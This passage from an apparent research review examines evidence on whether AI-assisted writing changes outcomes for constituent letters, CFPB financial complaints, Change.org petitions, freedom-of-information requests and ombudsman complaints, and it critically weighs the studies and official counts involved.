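| Average length of a reply, in words | 116 | 91 | 88 |
| Readers' rating, with no mention of AI | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Participants who were given whole drafts replied in half the time, partly because their replies were shorter. Per word, they saved about a third of the time. Sentence suggestions saved almost no time because participants had to choose between them, but participants who received them felt more strongly that they had written the emails themselves.

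People who received a whole draft changed little. They sent GPT-3's text unchanged in about a quarter of cases and threw it away and started again in only 2 of 120. That may be harmless for a routine letter, but it is riskier if the draft commits the legislator to a position or misreads what the constituent wants. The experiment did not test whether participants would catch such mistakes. They had no actual legislator to represent and no case files to check. Professional staff might edit more carefully, or less carefully after a long day.

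Readers also rated unedited GPT-3 replies, which scored 0.62, and generic automatic replies that real legislators had sent in an earlier field study, which scored 0.24. Half the readers saw a label on the AI-assisted replies saying that an AI tool had generated parts of them. The label lowered the score for edited whole drafts from 0.69 to 0.65, which could be chance, and for unedited AI replies from 0.62 to 0.56. Fu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the second drop, but their test statistic implies about 0.008, so the drop is probably real. Even with the label, readers much preferred both kinds of AI reply to the automatic ones.

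Kreps and Maurice Jakesch, another member of the Dispatch team, asked whether such replies also make people trust the legislator. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* (2023) describes their two experiments. In the first, each participant saw four replies to a constituent's query. A person wrote one with AI support, AI generated another under strong human oversight, and AI produced a third alone. The fourth was either an ordinary human reply or boilerplate. Participants then rated whether "the legislator can be trusted", and only some learned which replies involved AI. Boilerplate did badly, and the AI-assisted replies earned more trust, especially those with human involvement.

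The second experiment compared relevant AI replies with ones that missed the point. Kreps and Jakesch cautioned against overstating their results. Fu and colleagues cite earlier findings that bad output, such as repetitive text, may damage trust in representatives. The first trust experiment closely resembles the rating study for Dispatch in design, and the two teams overlap, so the studies do not fully count as independent confirmations.

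Both studies measured what people thought of a reply, not whether anyone in the office had considered the letter. GovLab notes that making replies easier to write will not necessarily make legislators more willing to act on what people tell them. Participants in the Dispatch study were also uneasy about AI-assisted replies. Those who had used whole drafts were keen to use such a tool for their own email but less comfortable with their legislators using it to answer them.

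### Whether people start to discount all mail

If everyone knows that AI can write convincing letters, citizens may conclude that writing is pointless. Kaylyn Schiff and Daniel Schiff of Purdue University tested this in a survey of American adults in June 2023. *Generative AI like ChatGPT could help boost democracy* describes how they showed participants an email to a state legislator about a bill on education funding. Some learned that ChatGPT had written it, and a control group saw the same email with no mention of AI. Some participants also read a warning that mass AI-generated messages could make politicians doubt whether messages were authentic.

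People who read the warning thought, more than the control group did, that legislators would pay less attention to emails and that emails would do less to change policymakers' minds. They still supported using AI for political messages. Learning that AI could write such messages did not make people more inclined to contact politicians, although half the sample had never done so and the researchers had expected an increase. This suggests that the effort of writing was not the main thing stopping them, at least for letters of opinion. People with a benefit claim at stake may behave differently.

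The survey recorded what people expected legislators to do, and they may have been wrong. It also presented the warning as a new idea, but most people have probably heard it many times by now. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) describes a planned survey experiment on whether such knowledge changes people's intention to write. There is even less evidence about staff. The legislators who distrusted formal letters in 2020 show that style can lead an office to discard mail, but no experiment has tested whether telling a random group of offices about AI letters changes how they treat real ones.

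### What offices report in 2025 and 2026

Offices complain mostly about volume. Lilly (2026), in *Casework Crisis*, wrote that the relentless growth of casework was keeping British MPs from their other roles. Davey (2026), in *The Slop Gap*, attributed a surge in demand on Parliament to AI making it easier to write to an MP. That fits the theory that people file more when filing is easier, but casework can also grow because public services are failing people. In the United States, a report by POPVOX, an organisation that works with Congress, found casework under severe strain and linked this to understaffed agencies (reported in Roll Call, 2026). People who can't get through to an agency turn to their representative, whether or not they use an AI assistant.

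The clearest reports of AI-related strain in Congress concern draft laws. In a submission to the House of Representatives, RadicalxChange said that requests to the office that drafts House bills rose by 72% in the first sixty days of the current Congress. The office's lawyers reported that cleaning up AI-drafted text from members' staff now took longer than drafting from scratch. RadicalxChange forecast that constituent mail would come under the same pressure next. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* likewise describes a problem created by legislators' own staff.

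Congressional staff can also use AI to write. McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices can use chatbots such as ChatGPT but not more advanced tools. The Washington Post, in a report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the few congressional rules on AI were poorly understood and seldom enforced, so each office largely decided for itself. When Representative Anna Paulina Luna was criticized for an amendment summary generated with Claude, she replied that most staff use AI. Constituents may therefore already receive replies like those in the Dispatch study, without the label that half its readers saw.

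Davey notes that the British MP Mike Reader was criticized for using AI to help answer constituents, and argues that the public holds politicians to a standard it does not apply to itself. The Dispatch participants had the same double standard, but with some reason, since people who use AI to express an opinion still hold it, while those who receive an AI-written reply cannot tell whether their representative has an opinion at all. Neblo (2025) testified to Congress that newsletters, social media posts and automated responses were failing to satisfy constituents, and attributed this to a mismatch in how citizens and officials think about representation.

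The experiments and the complaints from offices concern different kinds of letters. Kreps and Kriner sent letters giving opinions on policy, and the Dispatch participants answered letters about general concerns, while much of the strain on offices comes from casework. A casework letter contains facts that staff can check with the agency, so polished wording should matter less and a false sender should be easier to catch. Handling the letter also takes far more work than writing a reply, because someone has to pursue the case.

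## Do AI-written complaints and petitions succeed more often?

A complaint, like a casework letter to a representative, asks someone to fix a particular problem, so researchers can check whether the writer got any relief. The best data come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that takes complaints about banks, debt collectors, credit reporting companies and other financial firms. The CFPB forwards each complaint to the company rather than deciding it. The company usually responds within 15 days but may take up to 60, and reports whether it paid money, gave some other relief, such as new account terms, or only gave an explanation. The agency publishes that outcome and, if the writer consents, the text of the complaint.

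Researchers have used the records to estimate how many people complain with the help of AI and whether it works, since the records run from well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to well after it. Another team has studied petitions on the website Change.org. AI appears to help complaints somewhat, though the size of the effect is uncertain, and it had no measurable effect on petitions.

### How many complaints people write with AI

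Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, estimated that LLMs had written or substantially changed 15.3% of complaint text by August 2023, up from almost nothing. Their estimate for August 2024 was only slightly higher, at 17.7%.

Their method estimates the share of AI-written text from how often words occur, without identifying individual complaints. Suppose a word appears in 1% of the sentences that people write and 5% of those that an LLM writes. If it appears in 1.72% of this month's sentences, LLMs probably wrote about 18% of them. Liang and colleagues made this comparison for the whole vocabulary at once and chose the share that best fitted all the frequencies. They used complaints from 2021 as their sample of writing without AI.

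The estimate could be too high or too low. In the preprint, Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures with a known share of AI text, and its estimates were about two points too high, such as 17.1% for a true share of 15%. Correcting for this would lower the 2024 figure to about 16%. But the method misses AI text that people have edited heavily, and text from models that imitate human writing well, so Liang and colleagues suggest treating their figure as a lower bound. For the same reason, the levelling off after August 2023 may reflect better models rather than a shortage of new users.

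Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024 through a commercial detector, which scored each one for the probability that AI had helped write it. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if it scored at least 99%. By that standard, the AI share rose from near zero before ChatGPT to 9.8% in March 2024.

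The strict threshold probably explains most of the difference between the two studies. In a 2025 preprint, Shin and colleagues tested the detector, Winston AI, on 100 complaints from before ChatGPT and on ChatGPT-edited versions of them. The median score was 0.38% for the originals and 99.69% for the edited versions, but a quarter of the edited versions scored below 95.65%. A 99% threshold therefore catches between half and three quarters of AI-edited complaints. The detector flagged 9.8% of real complaints, so if these resemble the test set, people wrote between 13% and 20% of them with AI. The studies also count different things, since Liang and colleagues estimated a share of sentences and Shin and colleagues a share of complaints.

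Shin and colleagues chose a strict threshold because looser ones flagged more complaints from before ChatGPT, nearly all of which people must have written. A second detector, Originality.AI, flagged about 3% of complaints from the months before ChatGPT. It agreed with Winston AI on 94.1% of complaints, but high agreement is expected when both detectors classify the great majority as human. Two detectors that each flagged a random 5% would agree about 90% of the time.

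Errors of this size have little effect on an estimate of a trend, but they would matter to a complainant if a company ignored their letter because a detector had flagged it. Detectors also sometimes mistake the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text. This bias probably did not distort these two studies much, because both methods found very little AI text in complaints written before ChatGPT.

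AI drafting has also spread to the courts. *The New Pro Se* (2026) looked for typical AI vocabulary and other signs of AI prose in complaints filed without a lawyer in US federal courts. It reports a net increase in flagged complaints of 13.9% where people wrote their own document and 4.3% where they filled in a standard form. Theory predicts a smaller increase for forms, but AI prose is also easier to spot in free-form text.

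### Who adopted early

In the first months after ChatGPT's release, people were quickest to use AI for complaints in areas where many residents speak a language other than English at home. Shin and colleagues sorted ZIP codes into five groups by the share of such residents, which averaged around 4% in the lowest group and 60% in the highest. The two highest groups adopted AI first, but by 2024 adoption was similar across the groups.

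Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern for education. In the third quarter of 2024, the AI share was 19.9% in areas where relatively few adults had a bachelor's degree and 17.4% elsewhere. It was 10.9% in rural areas and 18.2% in highly urban ones. State estimates ranged from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, but the extremes were mostly small states with few complaints. California and New York were both close to 17%.

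These figures describe places rather than individual people, so in a ZIP code where most residents speak Spanish at home, the early users may have been the ones with fluent English. Even so, the pattern differs from that of most new technologies, which well-educated areas usually adopt first. It also differs from the Pennsylvania food stamp experiment, in which help with applying brought in people somewhat better off than the usual applicants.

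### Relief rates for AI-written complaints

After ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief for 49.3% of AI-written complaints and 39.9% of human-written ones. Shin and colleagues compared 244,407 complaints, about 10,000 of them AI-written. They excluded complaints with AI-detector scores between 5% and 99%. AI made no visible difference to speed, since companies were late with about 1% of responses both before and after ChatGPT's release.

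The gap of 9.4 percentage points does not show that AI caused the extra relief. People who use AI may complain about different problems or to different companies, or keep better records. Allowing for month, ZIP code and type of problem roughly halves the gap.

To deal with differences they could not observe, Shin and colleagues used instrumental variables, which make AI use more or less likely but have no other effect on the outcome. A lottery for free AI subscriptions would be ideal. Winners would use AI more than losers, and any difference in their success would have to come from AI, because luck is unrelated to the merits of a complaint. Shin and colleagues instead used two measures of the complainant's ZIP code from before ChatGPT: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Internet access makes AI available,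 and a language barrier makes it more useful.

Shin and colleagues first use a model to predict how likely each complaint is to be AI-written, given the ZIP code, the type of problem and other facts. The difference between this prediction and whether the writer actually used AI reflects everything else that influenced that choice. A second model then estimates the effect of AI on the chance of relief, holding constant that difference, the month, state, financial product, local income and education, and the meaning of the text. The estimated gain is 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.9 to 8.9. The model also implies that the people who chose to use AI would have done worse than average without it, so they describe AI as an "equalizer".

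### Testing the assumption behind the estimate

The estimate is valid only if internet access and language affect relief solely through AI use. That is doubtful, because neighbourhoods also differ in the debts people have and the companies they deal with. Shin and colleagues tested the assumption on 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before AI could have affected the results. Neither internet access nor language, both measured by ZIP code, had a statistically significant link with relief. In the preprint, internet access had a borderline link, which disappeared in the published version after the model also accounted for the meaning of the text.

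This test could easily miss a problem. So few complaints used AI that the share of non-English speakers could have affected relief only very slightly through AI use. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a direct effect ten times that size would still have passed the test. The test also cannot detect anything that changed in these neighbourhoods after 2022.

Shin and colleagues also found that, after ChatGPT's release, relief rates rose by 5.7 points more in ZIP codes that produced at least one AI-written complaint than in ZIP codes that produced none. They present this as support for their conclusion, but most of the increase must have had another cause. If one complaint in five used AI and each gained 6.9 points, the relief rate for the whole area would rise by only 1.4 points.

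Organised credit repair could make AI look more effective than it is, if the people doing it took up AI early. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database*, a post on an industry analyst's blog, describes "credit washers", who use template complaints to try to get debts removed from credit reports. Of the template complaints, 45.8% ended in non-monetary relief, compared with 20.6% of complaints in general, and they came disproportionately from certain ZIP codes in Texas, Florida and Georgia. Some of that relief is undeserved, because companies also record relief when they delete an accurate debt.

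Differences between companies may also explain some of the apparent effect of AI. Wang (2026), in *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, built a model to predict which CFPB complaints end in compensation and found systematic differences between companies. The main published estimate does not adjust for these differences. When Shin and colleagues did so in the preprint, by comparing complaints to the same company, the effect of AI shrank by 60%.

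| Estimate by Shin and colleagues | Gain from AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Simple difference in relief rates | 9.4 |
| Allowing for month, ZIP code and type of problem | 4 to 5 |
| Instrumental variables, main model in the preprint | 10.3 |
| Instrumental variables, linear model in the preprint | 29.6 |
| Instrumental variables, comparing complaints to the same company (preprint) | 4 to 5 |
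| Instrumental variables, main published estimate | 6.9 |

(The two estimates of 4 to 5 points convert reported odds into percentage points for a complaint with a 40% chance of relief.)

The estimates vary so much because the ZIP code measures predict AI use only weakly. A conventional calculation with such weak instruments would have a margin of error of tens of points. The published margin of two points therefore comes mostly from the mathematical form Shin and colleagues chose for the correction, and the preprint shows that other reasonable forms give very different answers. The conclusion that AI users would otherwise have done worse depends on the same correction, so it is also uncertain.

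All six estimates are positive, and a gain of about five points is plausible. Some of that gain may come from a change in who complains, since AI may have prompted complaints from people who would not otherwise have written. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether those people had stronger or weaker cases.

### The same facts in better prose

Experiments avoid these problems because researchers can change the wording of a complaint without changing the facts. Shin and colleagues ran three, with 1,010 participants in total. Participants imagined handling complaints for a financial company and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer money.

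Shin and colleagues first checked whether such people judge complaints as companies do. They asked 216 participants to rate real complaints from before 2022, half of which had won money. Participants rated the winning complaints higher on average (4.75 versus 4.20), but the small gap suggests that companies also rely on information outside the text, such as account records.

In another preliminary study, participants said they would most want an LLM to improve a complaint's clarity, coherence and professionalism, and cared less about politeness or assertiveness. Shin and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT rewrite 20 real complaints three times, once to improve each quality, without changing the content. Readers rated the new versions at least a point higher on all three qualities, whichever one the rewrite was meant to improve.

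| Participants | Complaints | Increase in rating from AI editing |
|---|---|---|
| 301 members of the public | 20 complaints, each rewritten in three ways | 0.31 |
| 303 graduates with experience in finance | The same | 0.32 |
| 406 people with experience in finance | 50 complaints, rewritten for clarity at the same length | 0.17 |

An increase of 0.31 is more than half the gap between complaints that had won money and those that had not, so wording has a fairly large effect. The smaller increase in the third experiment suggests that part of the benefit in the other two came from longer text, although the complaints also differed. None of the participants had a budget, a manager or access to the customer's account, so the ratings do not show how much more often a real company would pay.

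Better wording could raise the ratings for two reasons, with opposite implications for fairness. A clear complaint helps the reader understand what went wrong, so someone with a good case no longer loses because of a confusing letter. But a professional tone may also impress the reader regardless of the case, which would help people with bad claims just as much. Rewriting for professionalism had the largest effect in the first experiment, at 0.38 compared with 0.26 for clarity, but the difference could be due to chance. Researchers could separate the two reasons by testing whether AI editing helps valid complaints more than invalid ones. The same question arises when software judges complaints, and *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines how LLMs respond to the wording of bank complaints.

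Shin and colleagues propose that regulators check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts the same way, regardless of how well they are written. Such checks would protect people who complain without AI.

### Petitions on Change.org

Change.org lets anyone publish a petition and collect signatures and comments. In 2023 it added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that turns a short description of a cause into a full draft. After six months of trials, all users in the United States, Britain and Canada had the tool from 2 October 2023, but Australians got it in late December. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions from 2022 to 2024 and used the delay in Australia to measure the tool's effect in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2026).

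They subtracted the change in Australia from the change in the other three countries. For example, if petitions grew by 60 words in the United States and by 6 in Australia, the tool's effect would be 54 words. The method assumes that all four countries would have followed the same trend without the tool, as they had before its launch. It does not need an AI detector, but Corpus and colleagues built one for text from this tool and estimated that people used the tool for more than half of the petitions they wrote while they had access to it.

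The tool lengthened the median petition by 54 words, or 49%, from 110 words, and raised its reading level by one and a half school grades. Petitions also became more alike. Corpus and colleagues used software to score how similar each pair was in meaning, and the average score rose by 23%, from 0.240 to about 0.296. The most common verbs in titles had been short ones such as "stop" and "let", but "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent after the tool was introduced.

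Petitions did not attract more support. Corpus and colleagues counted a petition as successful if it got one comment within 30 days or ten signatures in total, a low bar they set because most petitions get almost no attention. Only 35% of petitions ever got a comment, and 39% reached ten signatures. With the tool, the share that got a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3. The share that reached ten signatures did not improve either. If the tool affected only the petitions written with it, an overall rise of 1.3 points would mean a rise of at most 2.7 points among those petitions. The study is good evidence against a large benefit but does not rule out a small one.

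Independent raters judged petitions from the period when the tool was available to be considerably better written and more persuasive than earlier ones, so bad writing was not the reason. Well-written petitions had attracted more support before the tool arrived, but afterwards that link weakened or even reversed. Galdin and Silbert found that tailored proposals on Freelancer.com lost their value in a similar way.

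The tool did not attract large numbers of less skilled writers either. The number of people starting petitions stayed close to what Corpus and colleagues had forecast from earlier trends. This is evidence against the prediction that people will write more when writing gets easier, at least where nobody's income depends on the result. Similarly, in Schiff and Schiff's survey, learning about AI did not make people more eager to contact politicians.

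Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access to the tool between their first and second petitions, the share that got a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. This is weak evidence that AI does harm, because second petitions did worse in every group, and the odds of getting a comment fell even further among people who had the tool both times. People whose first petition had failed did no better with the tool than without it, so the study found no sign of the equalising effect that Shin and colleagues reported for complaints.

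Events in one country could have distorted the comparison. The eleven weeks included the start of the war in Gaza and an Australian referendum on Indigenous representation, and both may have prompted petitions. But the results were similar when Corpus and colleagues added New Zealand and India, which also got the tool late, and when they left out petitions on civic topics.

The study offers three possible explanations for the lack of benefit. The drafts may have lacked substance, because a tool that starts from a short description has no details about the local school or road. Titles did become less specific. Readers may also have recognised AI prose and trusted it less, although the site did not tell them it offered an AI tool. Finally, writers may have cared less about a petition they had hardly written and shared it with fewer friends. This third explanation is plausible because most signatures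 come from people who follow a link from someone they know, but the study did not measure sharing.

### Why complaints and petitions may differ

A company has to respond to every complaint that the CFPB sends it, so an employee will normally read the text, and relief for one customer does not reduce the relief available to others. People can ignore a petition, however, so better writing helps only once someone has opened the page. Petitions also compete with one another for readers' limited attention.

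The two studies also cover different situations. Only about 4% of the complaints that Shin and colleagues compared were AI-written, so these stood out from the rest. On Change.org, everyone in a country got the tool at the same time. If readers there will sign only a limited number of petitions, improving all of them cannot raise the total number of signatures. A writer who alone had the tool might still have gained from it.

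People also probably used AI differently for complaints and petitions. Someone who complains about a wrong charge knows the date, the amount and what the bank said, and can give these details to an assistant. The Change.org tool needed only a brief description. An assistant that asks for details before drafting might do better with petitions too, though nobody has tested this on Change.org.

The results for complaints and petitions may be closer than they look. The lower estimates for complaints are gains of 4 to 5 points, and the petition study does not rule out a gain of up to 2.7 points.

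Neither study measures what a government did. Complaints sent through the CFPB go to private companies, which are overseen by a regulator and may pay $50 to close the file. An official who decides a benefit claim has to apply legal criteria and usually cannot settle a case to save time. Signature counts are even less direct evidence of a government decision. Petition writers on Change.org can declare victory themselves, and they did so for only 1.38% of petitions, including some with no signatures.

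### Whether the advantage lasts once everyone uses AI

The answer depends on whether companies judge each complaint by itself or against the others. Suppose a company grants relief for 40% of complaints, one complainant in ten uses AI, and AI raises the chance of relief by 7 points compared with everyone else. If the company keeps to its 40% total, AI users get relief about 46% of the time and the rest about 39%, so part of the AI users' gain comes at the expense of others. Once nearly everyone uses AI, its users are back at about 40%, and only the few who still write without it are worse off than before. If the company instead judges each complaint separately, everyone's chance rises to about 46% once everyone uses AI, and the company pays out more.

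Which of these happens probably depends on why wording matters. A clear account of a billing error is still clear when all the others are too, so the benefit of being understood should last. But the benefit of seeming unusually careful or well informed should disappear, as it did for applicants on Freelancer.com and apparently for petitions on Change.org.

Some companies may also start to discount complaints that sound like AI. Shin and colleagues thought it unlikely that many companies were using AI detectors during the period they studied, but expected companies to adapt as AI became common. They warn that discounting such complaints would do the most harm to people who struggle to write without help.

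Conditions have changed a great deal since their data ended in March 2024. The agency received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, four times as many as in 2023, according to its annual report (CFPB, 2026), and 88% of them concerned credit reporting (Orrick, *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025*, 2026). People who file now must also get past new warnings, which the Consumer Federation of America expects will intimidate them. A credit reporting company that receives millions of similar disputes is unlikely to read each one as closely as the participants in the experiments did, so an estimate from 2023 may not apply today.

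Shin and colleagues suggest that the CFPB build an AI writing aid into its complaint form. If the agency first offered the aid to a random half of complainants, it could compare the two groups' relief rates without relying on AI detectors or assumptions about ZIP codes. Offering it to everyone in some states and to nobody in others would then show whether the benefit remains when all complaints are well written.

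## What official counts show about information requests and complaints

The most plentiful evidence of what reaches government is public bodies' own counts of the requests and complaints they receive. The studies of bank complaints and online petitions did not measure this. Many of the official counts reached record highs in 2025 and 2026, and officials often blame AI. But the counts include every request, whoever wrote it, so a rise alone is not enough to identify the cause.

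### A search for services under strain

Schmitz and colleagues found their 84 cases of possible agentic flooding by searching 12 countries, including Estonia and Brazil. They used a language model with web search to list services where AI might be driving up demand, covering the same 13 areas of government in each country, such as tax, benefits and access to information. This produced 2,288 candidates, about 190 per country. They used further model calls to research each candidate and criticise the results, and one of the researchers made the final decision on each.

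A case had to meet three criteria. AI had to be able to make the service easier to use in a specific way, such as by writing a complaint that people can submit online. Demand had to have changed in a way that fitted this explanation, and a rising count alone was not enough. The government or a reputable outside source, such as an established newspaper or legal journal, had to have attributed the change to AI.

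Fewer than one in 25 candidates passed, and the third criterion was the hardest to meet. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. Courts and legal services had the most cases, with 19, followed by regulatory complaints with 10 and benefits with 9.

Schmitz and colleagues accept that their method, which found 84 cases, cannot show how common flooding is or how much of it AI caused. If AI had no effect on any of the 2,288 services, but someone wrongly blamed it for a rise in demand at 4% of them, the search would have found about 90 cases. It could also have found about 90 if AI had increased demand at half the services but officials rarely said so in public. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for demand over time, and some of those figures were already rising before ChatGPT's release.

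Anyone who doubts AI's role must explain why so many officials, in different countries and services, made the same mistake. But the officials may not have reached their conclusions independently. They read the same news about AI, and blaming AI is easier than admitting to a staff shortage or a failing service.

The dataset is better evidence of how people use AI. They mostly use it to write text that they then file by hand. Requests had become more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50. The difference may partly reflect what officials notice, since AI use is easier to see in a long letter than on a short form.

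### Britain's record number of information requests

UK central government bodies received 94,526 FOI requests in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 and the most since monitoring began in 2005 (Markson, 2026, *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*). In its guidance on AI, the ICO said that requesters' use of AI "may explain" the increase that many public authorities saw that year.

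Freedom of information (FOI) requests had also reached a record in 2024, for a reason unrelated to AI. The Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2025) attributed almost 90% of that year's increase to Britain's National Archives. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence began moving 9.7 million old military service records there. The ministry had treated requests for these files as routine business, but the archive handles them under the FOI Act, so they now appear in the statistics. The archive used to receive about 3,000 FOI requests a year, according to its *Freedom of Information performance and steps for improvement*. In 2025 it received 33,533, of which 30,037 were for service records.

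Subtracting the archive's requests from the total gives a clearer trend.

| FOI requests received | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All monitored central government bodies | 70,475 | 83,041 | 94,526 |
| National Archives | about 21,300 | about 32,500 | 33,533 |
| All other bodies | about 49,200 | about 50,500 | 60,993 |

Outside the archive, requests rose by only 3% in 2024 but by 21% in 2025. The headline figures therefore overstated the growth in ordinary requests in the first year and understated it in the second. In *Asking for more* (2026), Martin Rosenbaum, a journalist who specialises in FOI, also found a 21% rise for government departments alone. He thinks AI was probably one cause. The increases were particularly large at the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions, which decide immigration and benefit cases. This fits the theory that when writing takes less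 effort, requests increase most where people have a lot at stake.

The timing fits an AI explanation less well. ChatGPT had been free to use for two years before requests jumped, and the growth did not last. In the first quarter of 2026, requests to all bodies were 10% lower than a year earlier, according to the Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). The archive accounts for all of that fall, but requests to other bodies rose by only 1.4%. If AI caused the jump in 2025, its effect on central government may already have levelled off, though one quarter is too short a period to be sure.

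Departments became slightly slower, answering 88% of requests on time in the first quarter of 2026, down from 91% a year earlier. The overall rate hides this decline. It rose from 76% to 89%, mainly because the archive, which had hired more staff, went from 49% to 95%.

Refusals on cost grounds are a rough check on whether requests have become broader. Assuming the archive made no such refusals, the other bodies refused about 12.6% of requests on these grounds in 2024 and 14.7% in early 2026. The rise is modest but consistent with assistants encouraging people to ask for more. Refusals of vexatious or repeated requests stayed at about 3% of all refusals, so there is no sign of a surge in deliberately disruptive requests to central government.

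### Appeals in Scotland

People in Scotland who are unhappy with a public body's answer to a freedom of information (FOI) request can appeal to the Scottish Information Commissioner. Appeals rose by 83%, from 593 in 2024-25 to 1,084 in 2025-26, according to the Commissioner's *New measure aims to protect FOI rights from danger of 'AI overload'* (2026). Two people sent 120 of them within two months, and the Commissioner's office found evidence that these were entirely AI-generated. It closed them before the investigation stage.

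This is some of the best evidence that AI can cause a surge, since two people are unlikely to have written 120 appeals by hand in that time. But those appeals make up only about a quarter of the increase. Without them, the total would still have risen by 63%, and the Commissioner, David Hamilton, has published no estimate of how many of the other appeals involved AI. At a conference reported by mySociety, he described AI as one of several causes of the unprecedented number of requests.

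The rise also looks steeper because it is measured from 2024-25, when the number of appeals was fairly low at 593. Appeals had already risen by 29% to 626 in 2021-22, before ChatGPT was released (Scottish Information Commissioner, 2022). Scottish public bodies received just over 70,000 FOI requests in 2021-22 and almost 110,000 in a more recent period of four quarters, according to the Commissioner's *Open Update*. If the recent requests and appeals cover about the same period, there were roughly nine appeals per thousand requests in 2021-22 and ten more recently, so appeals grew over the longer run mostly because requests did.

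Requesters' success rates rose slightly as their numbers grew. They received some or all of what they asked for in 73% of cases in 2021-22 and in 76% more recently. In UK central government, reviewers at least partly overturned the refusal in 25% of internal reviews in 2023, 27% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. If the effort of writing had mainly kept out weak requests, these rates should have fallen. The rate for reviews may also have risen because public bodies made more mistakes.

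### Ireland, New Zealand and Australia

Irish public bodies received 46,277 FOI requests in 2025, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *2025 saw further increases in use of Freedom of Information*. Irish Legal News' *FOI requests rise to record levels* (2026) puts the increase at 11% in a year and 65% since 2014, when Ireland amended its law. The longer-term increase averages less than 5% a year, so growth in 2025 was faster than usual. But most of the increase since 2014 came either before ChatGPT was available or soon after a reform that abolished the application fee.

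New Zealand's agencies kept up with a record number of information requests in the first half of 2026. They completed 44,431, the most since reporting began in 2016 but only 3% more than in the previous six months. They answered 98.4% on time, a slightly higher share than before (Public Service Commission, 2026).

The Australian government cited a wave of AI-generated submissions when it considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, a case Schmitz and colleagues include in their dataset. Opposition and independent politicians attacked the plan as undemocratic. The government's claim needs more evidence, partly because a government that hopes to discourage requests benefits from describing them as the work of machines. Also, even if an agency counts its requests and recognises AI prose in them, it can't tell from this whether a bot sent a request or a citizen used AI to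 help with the wording.

### Thin evidence from the United States

US federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 FOIA requests in the 2025 fiscal year, up 13.7%, according to the US Department of Justice's *Summary of Fiscal Year 2025 Annual FOIA Reports Published*. The increase is close to Britain's 14%, but the US increase continued an existing trend. CJR's *Too many FOIA requests, too little transparency* reported that requests had nearly doubled in the five years to 2024, which works out to about 15% a year, so requests grew no faster in 2025 than before. Immigrants and their lawyers also file a large share of federal requests to get immigration files, and the number of these requests depends heavily on immigration policy.

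Nobody has published an estimate of how many federal requests people write with AI. The closest figure covers one department in one month. David Cuillier, who studies FOIA at the University of Florida, concluded that AI had at least partly written 29% or more of requests to the Department of Education in July 2026, compared with almost none before 2025. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) reports this figure but does not explain how Cuillier identified the AI text. It is surprising that he found almost none before 2025, since people were already using AI for about 15% of the text in financial complaints in August 2023.

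Some of the growth comes from bulk requests by organisations. CJR described automated systems, funded by right-wing donors, that were flooding federal FOIA offices. State and local offices also receive requests from companies that collect public records and sell the information to businesses seeking government contracts. Newsroom America reports that two of these companies, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send about 180,000 requests a year, and that a third, NationGraph, claims to send about 10,000 a day. At that rate, NationGraph would send more requests in a year than the whole federal government receives. AI has made such records more valuable to investors, so it can increase requests even when citizens don't use assistants.

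Local figures don't separate these causes. Ann Arbor, Michigan, received 581 requests in 2021 and 937 in 2025. Observer Today's *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests* (2026) reported that officials in Chautauqua County, New York, blamed AI programs for the overload when they asked for another paralegal, at a cost of $105,982. A county clerk who sees more requests in formal prose may not be able to tell whether they came from residents using chatbots or companies using templates.

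Delays are even harder to attribute to AI. The federal FOIA backlog reached a record high in the 2025 fiscal year, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. The department lost nearly half its staff in 2025, which could have caused long delays even without an increase in requests.

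### Complaints to ombudsmen

Britain's complaints bodies have seen a similar increase. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about councils and adult social care, received 27,625 complaints in its latest reporting year, 33% more than the year before. The count includes complaints that people bring too early, before the council has had a chance to respond. An assistant that sends users straight to the ombudsman could therefore raise the count without raising the number of complaints the ombudsman can investigate.

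In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum used FOI requests to collect three years of monthly figures from a dozen bodies, including the ombudsmen for financial services, housing, pensions and legal services, the parliamentary ombudsman, and bodies for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The figures vary from month to month, but Rosenbaum found a broad upward trend. People in the sector talk of AI as a major cause, but none of the bodies seems to have formally analysed its role, and Rosenbaum calls the evidence circumstantial.

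Complaints rose across a dozen bodies, so the cause has to be something that affects many kinds of complaint at once. A scandal in pensions, for example, would not increase complaints about solicitors. AI assistants could be the cause, but so could worse public services, tighter household budgets and a greater readiness to complain. The figures cannot separate these explanations, partly because they start around the time of ChatGPT's release or later and so do not show how fast complaints were growing before it.

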